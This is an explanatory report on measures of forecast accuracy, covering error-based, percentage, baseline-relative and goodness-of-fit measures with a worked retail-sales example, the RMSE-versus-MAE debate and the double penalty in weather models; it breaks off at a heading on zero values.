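# Measures of forecast accuracy: error-based, percentage-based, baseline-relative and goodness-of-fit

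## Forecast errors and what they can be compared with

A measure of forecast accuracy is a rule that turns a set of forecasts, and the values that later occurred, into one number. Shops forecast sales to decide how much to stock, and electricity companies forecast demand to decide how much to generate. Afterwards they need to judge how good the forecasts were and whether a different method would have done better. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, sorted more than forty such measures. One way to group them is by what the forecaster compares the error with, which may be nothing, the size of the actual values, the error of a simple rival forecast, or the variation in the data.

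### Actual values, forecasts and errors

A time series is a list of values in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales of one product. The actual value, written y, is the value that occurred. A point forecast, written f, is a forecast in the form of a single number, with no range or probabilities around it. The error is the gap between them:

e = y − f

When the error is the actual value minus the forecast, a positive error means that the forecast was too low, and a negative error means that it was too high. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), the source of much of the later vocabulary, uses this order, and Botchkarev treats it as the accepted one. Some writers subtract in the opposite order.

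In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use "error" to mean the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. In practice, a forecast error e usually also includes some avoidable error from a poor model, and the two can't be separated using e alone.

A forecast's horizon is how many steps ahead it looks, counted from the forecast origin, which is the last value known when the forecast is made. On Monday evening, a forecast for Tuesday's sales has a horizon of one day and a forecast for Friday's has a horizon of four. Averaging errors over very different horizons can mislead, because a method that does well at one horizon can do badly at another. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that recent ups and downs may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while the trend and the season may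 matter most 400 steps ahead.

### Training and hold-out periods

To test a model, forecasters split the series into a training period, used to fit the model, and a later hold-out period, kept back for the test. The differences between the training data and the model's fitted values are called residuals. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos note that residuals are always for one-step forecasts, whereas forecast errors come from the hold-out period and can be for forecasts many steps ahead.

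Small residuals are weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a flexible enough model can fit any past data. Suppose a shop sold 90, 110, 85, 105, 90 and 110 units of Product A on six successive days. A polynomial of degree five passes exactly through all six points, so every residual is zero. The same curve forecasts 705 units for the seventh day and 3,205 for the eighth, when the shop actually sold 100 and 120. Real models seldom fail this badly, but a model with many adjustable parts similarly fits the random variation in the training period along with the pattern, and that variation does not recur. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) sets out 32 principles for testing forecasts, one of which is not to choose a time-series model by its fit within the sample. It adds that forecasters, including academics, often break such principles.

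Keeping the two periods apart takes some care. Hewamalage and colleagues describe several ways that information about the future leaks into training. A researcher may smooth or rescale the whole series before splitting it, so that hold-out values affect the training data. Or a model meant to forecast tomorrow may need today's full totals, which aren't available until midnight, although the people who use the forecast work from nine to five.

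The forecaster also chooses how many origins to use. With a fixed origin, the forecaster makes every forecast from the same point. For a single series, this yields only one forecast per horizon, all from the same stretch of the calendar, so an unusual period such as a quiet January can distort the result. With a rolling origin, the forecaster repeatedly moves the starting point forward and forecasts again, collecting many errors at each horizon. However, data used to test earlier forecasts then become training data for later ones, which creates more opportunities for data leakage.

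### The example data

Product A's hold-out period is the five days after the six above, and two models forecast its sales for those days. Model 1 forecasts 100 every day. Model 2's forecasts are close to actual sales for the first four days but far off on the fifth. The shop also sells Product B, a slow mover, and forecasts that it will sell 2 units every day.

| Hold-out day | Product A: actual | Model 1: forecast | Model 1: error | Model 2: forecast | Model 2: error | Product B: actual | Product B: forecast | Product B: error |
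|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 118 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 82 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 108 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 58 | 32 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Five days are enough to do every calculation by hand, but far too few to judge a real forecasting method. The example includes two things that cause trouble in practice, one very large error and a day when a product had no sales.

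The table alone does not show which model is better for Product A, because that depends on which errors matter most to the shop. A shop that can absorb small misses but not a bad shortage would be wary of Model 2, which forecast 58 units on the fifth day, when sales were 90. A shop that mostly cares about the typical day would prefer Model 2.

### Baselines

A baseline is a simple forecast to compare a model with. One baseline, the naive forecast, repeats the last observed value. Product A sold 110 units on the last training day, so a forecaster who makes all five forecasts that evening predicts 110 for each day. A forecaster who makes a new forecast each evening predicts 110, 100, 120, 80 and 110, because each forecast equals the previous day's sales.

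The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's sales. Product A's record is one day too short for this, because the forecast for the first hold-out day requires sales from seven days before and the record begins six days before.

The mean forecast is the average of the past values, here 590 / 6, or about 98.3 units a day. Some measures instead use the mean of the hold-out values, which for Product A is exactly 100. Nobody could have known that figure on the last training day, so it can be used for comparison but not as a forecast.

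Each baseline is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. According to *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, the mean is optimal when sales vary randomly around a stable level. The naive forecast is optimal for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each value equals the one a season earlier plus noise. Real series come close to these patterns often enough to make the baselines hard to beat. The chapter cites Morlidge, who found that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than the naive one.

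A chart is no substitute for comparing forecast errors with those of a baseline. Hewamalage and colleagues show that a naive forecast with a rolling origin looks excellent when plotted over the actual values, because its line has the same shape one step late and viewers notice the small horizontal gap rather than the vertical one. The vertical gap is the error, and it can be large. On a true random walk, any model that seems to beat the naive forecast has done so by luck.

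### Four questions about the same error

The four families of measures correspond to four questions that a forecaster can ask about an error.

| Family | Question | A measure that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error-based | How large is the error? | Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign |
| Percentage-based | How large is it compared with the actual values? | Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the errors as percentages of the actual values |
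| Baseline-relative | How large is it compared with a simple forecast's error? | Mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the MAE divided by the naive forecast's average error in the training period |
| Goodness-of-fit | How large is it compared with the variation in the data? | R-squared, the share of the variation in the actual values that the forecasts account for |

Model 2 missed Product A's sales by 2 units on each of the first four days, and the forecast for Product B missed by 2 units on days two and three. These six errors are equal in units. As a percentage of sales, the error is 2% for Product A on day one and 50% for Product B on day three. For Product B on day two, the percentage is undefined because sales were zero. Compared with a baseline, Model 2 looks good on day one, when the naive forecast of 110 missed by 10 units. Over the five days, Product A's sales had a range of 40 units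 and Product B's had a range of 4, so an error of 2 units is a twentieth of Product A's range and half of Product B's.

The last three families exist largely because people want to compare errors across series of different size. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, observed that organisations often rely on one method for a whole type of data. A company may adopt a method because it was accurate for most of its products and then base its cash-flow forecasts on it. To judge that accuracy, the company has to compare errors on products whose series differ in size. Armstrong and Collopy judged the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, unreliable and unsuitable for such comparisons. Forecasters call measures like RMSE scale-dependent, meaning that they are in the units of the data.

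Percentage errors have no units, but a MAPE of 1% can still be good for one series and poor for another that hardly moves. Hewamalage and colleagues give this as their main argument for comparing forecasts with a benchmark.

All four families are in current use, sometimes within one paper. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) reports the MAE and RMSE, a symmetric variant of the percentage error, the MASE and R-squared. Its main measure is the MASE, with a weekly seasonal naive forecast as the baseline. The paper gives as reasons that the ordinary percentage error is undefined on days when a house uses no electricity, and that the houses differ fivefold in scale.

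Practitioners have shifted from squared-error measures towards percentage-based ones. Botchkarev compiled four surveys of which measures people use. In 1982 the mean square error (MSE, the average of the squared errors) and its square root led with 34%, ahead of the MAE at 18% and the MAPE at 15%. By 1995 the MAPE had 52% and the squared measures 10%, and in 2007 the MAPE still led with 44%. The surveys used different respondents and methods, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

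### How researchers have sorted the measures

The division into four families is a convention. Some researchers have grouped the measures differently, and their reasons explain much about how the measures work.

Botchkarev knows of no formal classification earlier than the one by Makridakis and Hibon (1995), in *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*. They placed fourteen measures in a table whose rows separated absolute measures, measures relative to another method, and measures relative to the size of the errors. The columns gave the purpose, which was evaluating a single method, comparing several, or comparing with a benchmark. The MAPE and its median version each appeared in two cells, which Botchkarev counts as a defect because categories should not overlap. This criticism seems a little harsh, since the table sorted measures partly by use and a measure can have two uses. Makridakis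 and Hibon preferred the symmetric MAPE and the MSE for reporting one method's results. For comparing a method with a benchmark, they preferred the gap between its MAPE and that of a version of the naive forecast.

In a 2006 article on intermittent demand, where many values in a series are zero, Hyndman proposed four types of accuracy measure: scale-dependent measures such as the MAE, percentage measures such as the MAPE, relative measures, which divide each error by a baseline's error, and scale-free measures such as the MASE. Many authors have adopted this list. Botchkarev objects that if measures are classified by whether they carry units, there are only two classes, and percentage and relative measures are both scale-free. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) still lists scale-independent and percentage measures as separate categories, although percentage measures are also scale-independent.

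Hyndman and Koehler's list, from the same year, has five groups: scale-dependent measures, measures based on percentage errors, measures based on relative errors, relative measures, and scaled errors. The last three all involve a baseline, but they differ in when the division happens. Suppose a forecaster wants to compare Model 1 on Product A with the naive forecast of 110.

- Dividing Model 1's error by the naive error day by day, and then averaging the ratios, gives a measure based on relative errors. It breaks down on day four, when Product A sold 110 and the naive error was zero.
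- Averaging each forecast's errors over the hold-out period, and then dividing one average by the other, gives a relative measure. It needs several forecasts of the same series, because with only one it collapses into a relative error.
- Dividing by the average error that the naive forecast made in the training period gives a scaled error. The divisor is the same for every hold-out day, and it is available even when there is only one forecast to judge.

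Botchkarev tried to get behind all such lists by taking the measures apart. Every basic measure, on this account, is the product of three choices:

measure = G [ N × D(y, f) ]

D is the distance between an actual value and its forecast. It can be the plain error, the absolute error, the squared error, or the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value, either signed or absolute. N is the normalisation, a multiplier that adjusts for scale. It can be 1, or 1 divided by the actual value, by the actual value's distance from the mean, by the sum of actual value and forecast, or by the larger or smaller of the two. G is the aggregation, which combines the results into one number by taking their arithmetic mean, median, geometric mean or sum.

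The choice of distance matters because plain errors can cancel out. Model 1's five errors on Product A are 0, 20, −20, 10 and −10, so their average is zero, the same as a perfect model's. Absolute and squared errors cannot cancel, but they don't show whether the forecasts run too high or too low. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight, which matters a great deal for Model 2 because it has a miss of 32. Hyndman's scale-dependent group includes both absolute and squared measures, while Botchkarev's grid separates them.

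In this scheme, the MAE combines the absolute error, no normalisation and the mean. Normalising by the actual value and multiplying by 100 gives the MAPE, and replacing its mean with a median gives the median absolute percentage error. Forecasters can choose each part to suit the purpose, and the empty cells of the grid are measures that nobody has adopted. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a very similar scheme by Koutsandreas and colleagues, which classifies measures by whether they use squared or absolute errors, how the scale is removed, and which operator summarises the errors. But Hewamalage and colleagues arrange their own catalogue by Hyndman and Koehler's groups, adding one for rankings and one for transformations such as logarithms.

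Some measures fall outside the grid. Botchkarev puts those that combine two basic measures in a separate category of composite measures. The MASE belongs there because it is one MAE divided by another. Measures that normalise only after aggregating, such as the RMSE divided by the mean of the data, form another category.

R-squared has no cell in the grid and appears in neither of the 2006 lists. Forecasters probably omit it deliberately, since "do not use R-square" is one of Armstrong's principles. This report gives it a separate family because people who build forecasting models report it, as the electricity benchmark does. However, it in effect shares a measure with the baseline family, because R-squared is one minus the relative squared error (RSE) over the same values. The RSE divides the total squared error by the total squared distance of the actual values from their mean. Hewamalage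 and colleagues classify its square root as a comparison with a benchmark, the mean, while Botchkarev classifies it as normalisation by variability. Both descriptions are correct, because a forecaster who predicts the mean every day, as Model 1 does on Product A, makes errors equal to the data's deviations from the mean.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values, is a similar border case in the percentage family. Hewamalage and colleagues list it with the percentage measures. It also equals the MAE divided by the mean of the data, and Botchkarev puts it in that form among the measures whose last step is normalisation.

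## Errors in the units of the data: MSE, RMSE and MAE

The simplest accuracy measures use the errors and nothing else. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean squared error (MSE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

RMSE = √MSE

The MAE is in the units of the data, which for the shop are units sold. The MSE is in squared units, which are hard to picture. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of "squared dollars". The RMSE, the square root of the MSE, is in the original units and ranks models on a series in the same order as the MSE. According to the chapter, forecasters call the MAE the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. Statisticians use the same abbreviation for the median absolute deviation.

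For Product A, the calculation runs as follows.

| Hold-out day | Model 1: absolute error | Model 1: squared error | Model 2: absolute error | Model 2: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Total | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Mean | MAE 12 | MSE 200 | MAE 8 | MSE 208 |
| Square root of MSE | | RMSE 14.14 | | RMSE 14.42 |

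Model 2 has the lower MAE, but Model 1 has the lower MSE and RMSE. The fifth day causes the disagreement. Model 2's miss of 32 units that day makes up 80% of its total absolute error and 98% of its total squared error. Over the first four days, Model 2 is much more accurate on both measures, with an MAE of 2 against 12.5 and an RMSE of 2 against 15. Over all five days, the difference in RMSE is very small. If Model 2 had forecast 59 units for the fifth day instead of 58, its MSE would have been 195.4, lower than Model 1's. Its MAE would stay below Model 1's until its miss that day reached 52 units.

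One unusual actual value can also make MAE and MSE rank the same two forecasts differently. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is 11 every month, and the other follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The zigzag forecast is better on both measures, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If one month's demand is changed from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25.

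*Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a comparison of the two measures for ocean forecasts, gives an identity that explains this:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The identity gives 200 = 144 + 56 for Model 1 and 208 = 64 + 144 for Model 2. Model 2's errors are smaller on average but much more uneven in size, which raises its RMSE.

### The optimal point forecast

A forecaster who knows in advance which measure will be used can choose a forecast to suit it. If the forecaster also knows the probability of each possible outcome, the optimal point forecast is the single number with the lowest expected score on that measure. This number can differ between squared and absolute error.

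Take squared error first. Let Y stand for the uncertain outcome, μ for its mean and f for the forecast. The error can be split into two parts:

Y − f = (Y − μ) + (μ − f)

Squaring both sides gives (Y − μ)² + 2(Y − μ)(μ − f) + (μ − f)². Now take the average over all possible outcomes. The average of Y − μ is zero by the definition of a mean, so the middle term vanishes, which leaves:

expected squared error = variance of Y + (μ − f)²

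The forecaster cannot change the variance. The other term is zero when f equals μ and positive otherwise, so the optimal forecast is the mean, and the variance is the lowest expected squared error any forecast can have.

For absolute error, start with any forecast f and raise it by an amount d, small enough that no possible outcome lies between the old forecast and the new one. Every outcome at or below f is now d further away, and every outcome above f is d closer. The expected absolute error therefore changes by:

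d × [probability that Y is at or below f − probability that Y is above f]

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering it does so as long as more than half lies below. The expected absolute error is therefore smallest when the forecast splits the probability evenly, which makes it a median.

The mean roll of a fair die is 3.5. Any number from 3 to 4 is a median, since at most half of the faces lie above it and at most half below.

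| Forecast for a die roll | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.17 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 1.83 |

For a roll of a fair die, a forecast of 3.5 minimizes both expected MSE and expected MAE, because the faces are symmetric around that number. If the six is changed to a twelve, no forecast minimizes both, because the mean, which minimizes MSE, rises to 4.5, while the medians, which minimize MAE, are still the numbers from 3 to 4.

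Sales data often look like rolls of the repainted die, with many ordinary days and a few very good ones, so the choice between mean and median matters. Means can be added, so thirty rolls total 135 on average, which is thirty times the mean of 4.5. Thirty times the median of 3.5 is only 105, so a shop that ordered a month's stock by adding up median forecasts would run short. The median is right for a manager who wants a number that sales are as likely to exceed as to fall below. But it can be useless for a slow-moving product, because it is zero if the product sells nothing on more than half of the days.

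### Measures that are consistent for the mean or the median

People who ask for a forecast seldom say whether they want a mean or a median. The meteorologists Murphy and Daan wrote in 1985 that forecasters should receive a "directive", such as an instruction to forecast the mean, and that the measure should match it. Gneiting (2010) developed this idea in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, arguing that the person who wants the forecast should either announce the measure beforehand or name the feature of the distribution that the forecast should give. Gneiting supports the argument with a simulated asset price, on which a fixed and far too low forecast had a slightly better MAE than the true mean.

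The formal notion is consistency. Write S(f, y) for the score of a forecast f when the actual value turns out to be y, with lower scores better. The measure S is consistent for the mean if, whatever the distribution of outcomes, the mean's expected score is at least as good as any other forecast's:

E[S(μ, Y)] ≤ E[S(f, Y)] for every f

An error measure is strictly consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if only forecasts of that quantity minimize the expected error. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error is strictly consistent for the median. For some quantities no such measure exists. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk.

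Squared error is not the only measure that is consistent for the mean. Subject to mild technical conditions, the consistent measures are exactly the Bregman functions, which have the form:

S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

Here φ is any convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. The score is the height of the curve at y above its tangent at f. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the ordinary squared error, (y − f)². The mean μ is optimal for every choice of φ. The expected score of a forecast f minus that of μ is φ(μ) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(μ − f), which is the height of the curve at μ above its tangent at f. This is never negative, because a convex curve never falls below its tangents.

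Two measures from this class can still rank real models differently. With φ(x) = x³, which is convex for positive numbers, the score becomes (y − f)²(y + 2f). On Product A, Model 1 averages 60,000 on this score and Model 2 averages 43,166, so Model 2 does better, although Model 1 had the lower MSE. The cubic score gives more weight to errors at high sales levels, and Model 2's large miss came on a day with a low forecast. Over many days, a forecaster who knew the mean would expect to beat both models under either measure. Neither model forecasts the mean exactly, so their ranking depends on which measure from the class the shop uses.

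A similar class of measures makes the median the optimal forecast. For example, the median is still optimal for the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, instead of between the values themselves.

Consistency also affects whether a comparison is fair. Training adjusts a model to minimize a measure, called the loss, on the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods by MAE when the new method was trained on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. The rivals therefore learned to forecast the mean but were scored as forecasts of the median.

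### Squared error and smoothed weather forecasts

A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which may not resemble any of them. Suppose the shop knows that a big order will add 100 units to its usual 100 on one of the next five days, with each day equally likely. Forecasting 120 units every day gives a total squared error of 8,000. Forecasting the order on one particular day gives a total of zero if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the forecast is off by 100 units on both the guessed day and the day the order comes, and the total is 20,000. A guess is wrong four times in five, so its expected total is 16,000. The flat forecast's error is half that, although the shop will not sell 120 units on any day.

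Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place scores worse than one that predicts no storm. The problem affects them more than most forecasters because squared error dominates their field. Of the 63 forecasting papers Gneiting counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error and 8 used absolute error.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much smoothing this produces. Let the actual values have a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With both averages at zero, the expected squared error is:

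σ² + 1 − 2σρ

For a given ρ, the expected squared error is smallest when σ = ρ. If a model can reach a correlation of only 0.5 with the actual weather at some scale, it scores best by halving the variation it forecasts there, which lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.75 without any gain in skill. Fine detail is harder to predict than broad patterns, especially at long horizons, so training removes the detail.

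Subich and colleagues tested this on GraphCast, a machine-learning model of the global weather from Google DeepMind. In its five-day forecasts, features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km had already lost a quarter of their energy, and smaller features had lost more. To fix this, the researchers rewrote the squared error as two terms:

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The first term penalises the wrong amount of variation, and the second penalises a poor match with the actual weather. The σ in the second term lets a model reduce its penalty by forecasting less variation. Replacing that σ with the larger of σ² and 1 removes this incentive and moves the optimum to σ = 1. The researchers applied the new formula separately at each spatial scale and used it to train GraphCast further, which took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor.

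The estimated effective resolution of the retrained model is about 160 km, compared with 1,250 km for the original. This eightfold improvement is only a rough guide because the two figures use different definitions. The original model loses energy at small scales, while the retrained one eventually has too much. The results for storms are easier to interpret. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions forecast the storm's position to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the original underestimated intensity, and more so at longer horizons. The retrained version was about as accurate on intensity as the weather analyses it started from, and the two versions had equivalent position errors.

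The trade-off with RMSE also appears at finer scales. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model that forecasts UK weather on a 1.5 km grid with squared error, and another with a loss that compares forecasts with actual weather by scale and location. Against weather station observations for 2023, the squared-error version generally had a slightly lower RMSE, most clearly for rain. But its rain was weak and spread out, while the other version's rain was closer to radar observations and usually scored better when the test allowed for small misplacements. Both versions underestimated the heaviest rain.

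A smooth forecast is right for a user who needs the mean rainfall at one spot, and its lower RMSE correctly reflects that. But someone who has to issue storm warnings from a single forecast needs realistic extremes, and for that purpose a forecast with a lower RMSE can be worse.

### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Geoscientists have argued for two decades about whether to report the RMSE or the MAE. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) called the RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on the average size of the errors, how unevenly their sizes are spread, and the square root of the number of errors. They recommended using the MAE for all comparisons of average error.

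They illustrated the point with sets of four errors that all have an MAE of 2 but an RMSE ranging from 2 to 4. The RMSE is 2 when all four errors are 2, and 4 when three forecasts are perfect and the fourth misses by 8. In general, the RMSE lies between the MAE and √n times the MAE, so the upper limit grows with the number of errors, n. The RMSE reaches that limit only when a single forecast accounts for all of the error.

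Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that the RMSE varying while the MAE is fixed shows only that the two measures are different, since the MAE can also vary while the RMSE is fixed. They also responded to a claim in a later paper by Willmott's group that measures based on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b. The counterexample used distances of 2, 3 and 4, whose squares break the rule because 16 is more than 4 + 9. This shows that the MSE breaks the rule, but the RMSE obeys it because it is straight-line distance divided by √n.

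Chai and Draxler's main argument concerned normally distributed errors. They generated such errors at random with a standard deviation of 1, in sets of 4 to a million. With only four errors, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48, so examples as small as Willmott and Matsuura's reveal little about any measure. In every set of 100 or more, the RMSE was within 5% of the true value. The MAE settled at 0.80, close to its theoretical value of √(2/π). For normal errors, the RMSE is therefore about 1.25 times the MAE, and it directly estimates the standard deviation.

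The ratio of RMSE to MAE is a useful check on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. It is about 1.15 for errors spread evenly over a range, and about 1.41 for errors that follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values than the normal distribution. Model 1's ratio on Product A is 1.18 and Model 2's is 1.80. Chai and Draxler mention an earlier comparison of their group's model with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, where the ratio ran from 1.63 to 2.29. Those errors can't have been close to normal, which weakens the case for assuming that model errors usually are.

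Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argued that neither side could win, because each measure is optimal for a different kind of error. The reasoning asks which model makes the observed data most probable. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of that probability is:

−n log σ − (n/2) log(2π) − (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / (2σ²)

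Only the last term depends on the model's forecasts, so for a given σ the most probable model is the one with the smallest sum of squares, and hence the smallest RMSE. For Laplace errors with a width b, the corresponding expression is:

−n log(2b) − (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / b

If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the most probable model is the one with the smallest MAE. The derivation therefore supports the MAE for Laplace errors, not for uniformly distributed errors as Chai and Draxler suggested. Hodson traces the debate over squared and absolute error back more than two centuries. In 1920 Fisher showed that squared error was theoretically optimal for normal errors, but he let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often worked better in practice because real observations include outliers.

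Hodson's advice is hard to follow when the models under comparison have different kinds of error. When the width of each curve is set to fit Product A's errors as well as possible, Model 1's errors are about 1.7 times as probable under the normal curve as under the Laplace curve, while Model 2's are nearly five times as probable under the Laplace curve as under the normal curve. Five errors are far too few to draw conclusions from, but the example shows how the RMSE can suit one model and the MAE another. For such cases Hodson recommends comparing the probabilities themselves. This favours Model 2, whose errors under the Laplace curve are about four times as probable as Model 1's under the normal curve. The resulting score has no units, so it means little to a shop manager.

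Hodson also suggests transforming the data until the errors look normal, for instance by taking logarithms of river flows. This also changes the optimal forecast. The geometric mean minimizes expected squared error on the logarithms, and for a fair die it is about 3.0, while the arithmetic mean is 3.5. Forecasters who want the arithmetic mean would have to correct for the difference afterwards.

Hodson and Gneiting address different questions. When errors are symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, so RMSE and MAE have the same ideal forecast. The choice of measure then affects only how reliably a limited sample identifies the better model, which is Hodson's subject. When outcomes are skewed, RMSE rewards forecasting the mean and MAE rewards forecasting the median, so the forecaster has to choose between them before considering reliability.

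The dispute continued after Chai and Draxler's reply. In 2017 an article in Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, argued again that measures based on squares overestimate average error, and do so erratically. Chai and Draxler recommend reporting several measures. Hodson thinks that reporting both RMSE and MAE without saying which one matters leaves the decision to readers, who know less about the model. Reporting both seems worthwhile if the author also says which one will decide the comparison, since their ratio reveals large errors that neither shows alone.

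### Scale dependence

All three measures are scale-dependent, so a score can only be judged relative to the size of the values in the series. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units and very poor for one that sells 30.

Averaging such scores over many series causes a worse problem. If one series is ten times the size of another and equally hard to predict, its errors count ten times as much in an average MAE and a hundred times as much in an average MSE. For example, Model 1's forecast for Product A has an MSE of 200 and the shop's forecast for Product B has an MSE of 2, so the average is 101. A perfect forecast for Product B would lower the average only to 100, while making Model 1's errors 1% smaller would lower it to about 99.

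The M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Zellner claimed in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the contest because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) likewise attributed good MSE scores entirely to a small number of series and to the effects of scale.

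Rankings that rest on so few series are unstable. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* ranked the same forecasting methods on different samples of the M-competition series and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Agreement averaged 0.20 for rankings by RMSE and 0.50 for rankings by mean absolute percentage error.

Chatfield returned to the subject in a comment printed with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). Squared error is a reasonable choice for a single series, Chatfield wrote, but averaging it over a group of series "can be disastrous", and readers should disregard the M-competition's MSE results. Chatfield proposed a test: multiplying one series by a constant, as when a company reports in pounds instead of dollars, should not affect the comparison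 of methods. The average MSE fails this test. If the shop counted Product B in single pieces rather than packs of 24, its MSE would rise from 2 to 1,152 and dominate the average.

Dividing every score by one constant, such as the mean of the whole dataset, removes the units but shrinks the errors on large and small series by the same factor, so the large series still dominate. The divisor has to differ from series to series. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even dividing each series by its own mean doesn't solve the problem for many changing series, such as those with strong trends. If sales grow from 10 units to 1,000, the mean of the whole series is far too high for the early errors and too low for the late ones. Scaled errors, such as the MASE, instead divide by the errors of a baseline forecast.

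Deep-learning papers on forecasting usually deal with scale by standardising each series before computing the MSE and MAE. They subtract the mean of the training period and divide by its standard deviation, s. An error of e becomes e/s, so the MSE becomes an average of e²/s². GraphCast's training loss similarly divides the errors in pressure, temperature, wind and humidity by separate standard deviations so that they can be added together.

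Standardised scores pass Chatfield's test because changing the units of a series scales e and s by the same factor. They allow a fair comparison between models that use the same data, training period and values of s. Dividing by a constant leaves the optimal forecast for each series unchanged, so the mean is still optimal under the standardised MSE and the median under the standardised MAE.

Standardised scores do not allow comparisons between datasets. A forecast of the training mean would score roughly 1 if the hold-out period resembled the training period, but often it does not, so 1 is not a reliable reference point. Product A's training sales have a standard deviation of 10.3, which gives Model 1 a standardised MSE of 1.89 and Model 2 one of 1.97. Model 1 forecast the exact mean of the hold-out period and still scored far above 1, because sales varied more in those five days than in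 the six before. A lower score on another dataset could equally reflect a better model, a less variable hold-out period or an unusually variable training period.

Standardising also shifts the weight between series. A series that barely moved in training has a very small s, so if it later becomes active it can dominate the average, however unimportant it is to the business. The scores also no longer have a practical unit, so a manager who reads that a model has a standardised MSE of 0.3 cannot work out how many units its forecasts miss by unless the paper reports s for each series.

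## Errors as a percentage of each actual value: MAPE

Dividing each error by the actual value for the same day also removes the units, and it leaves a number that a shop manager can read at once. The result is the absolute percentage error. Its average over n forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = 100% × (|e₁|/y₁ + |e₂|/y₂ + … + |eₙ|/yₙ) / n

The formula assumes positive actual values. If some are negative, forecasters divide by the size of the actual value and ignore its sign.

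| Hold-out day | Product A: actual | Model 1: absolute error | Model 1: percentage | Model 2: absolute error | Model 2: percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 16.67% | 2 | 1.67% |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 25.00% | 2 | 2.50% |
| 4 | 110 | 10 | 9.09% | 2 | 1.82% |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 11.11% | 32 | 35.56% |
| Mean | | 12 | 12.37% | 8 | 8.71% |

Model 2 has the lower MAPE, as well as the lower MAE. Model 1 missed by 20 units on both the second and third days, but the third day's miss counts 1.5 times as much because sales were lower that day. Most of MAPE's peculiarities come from this difference in weight.

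### Zeros and values near zero
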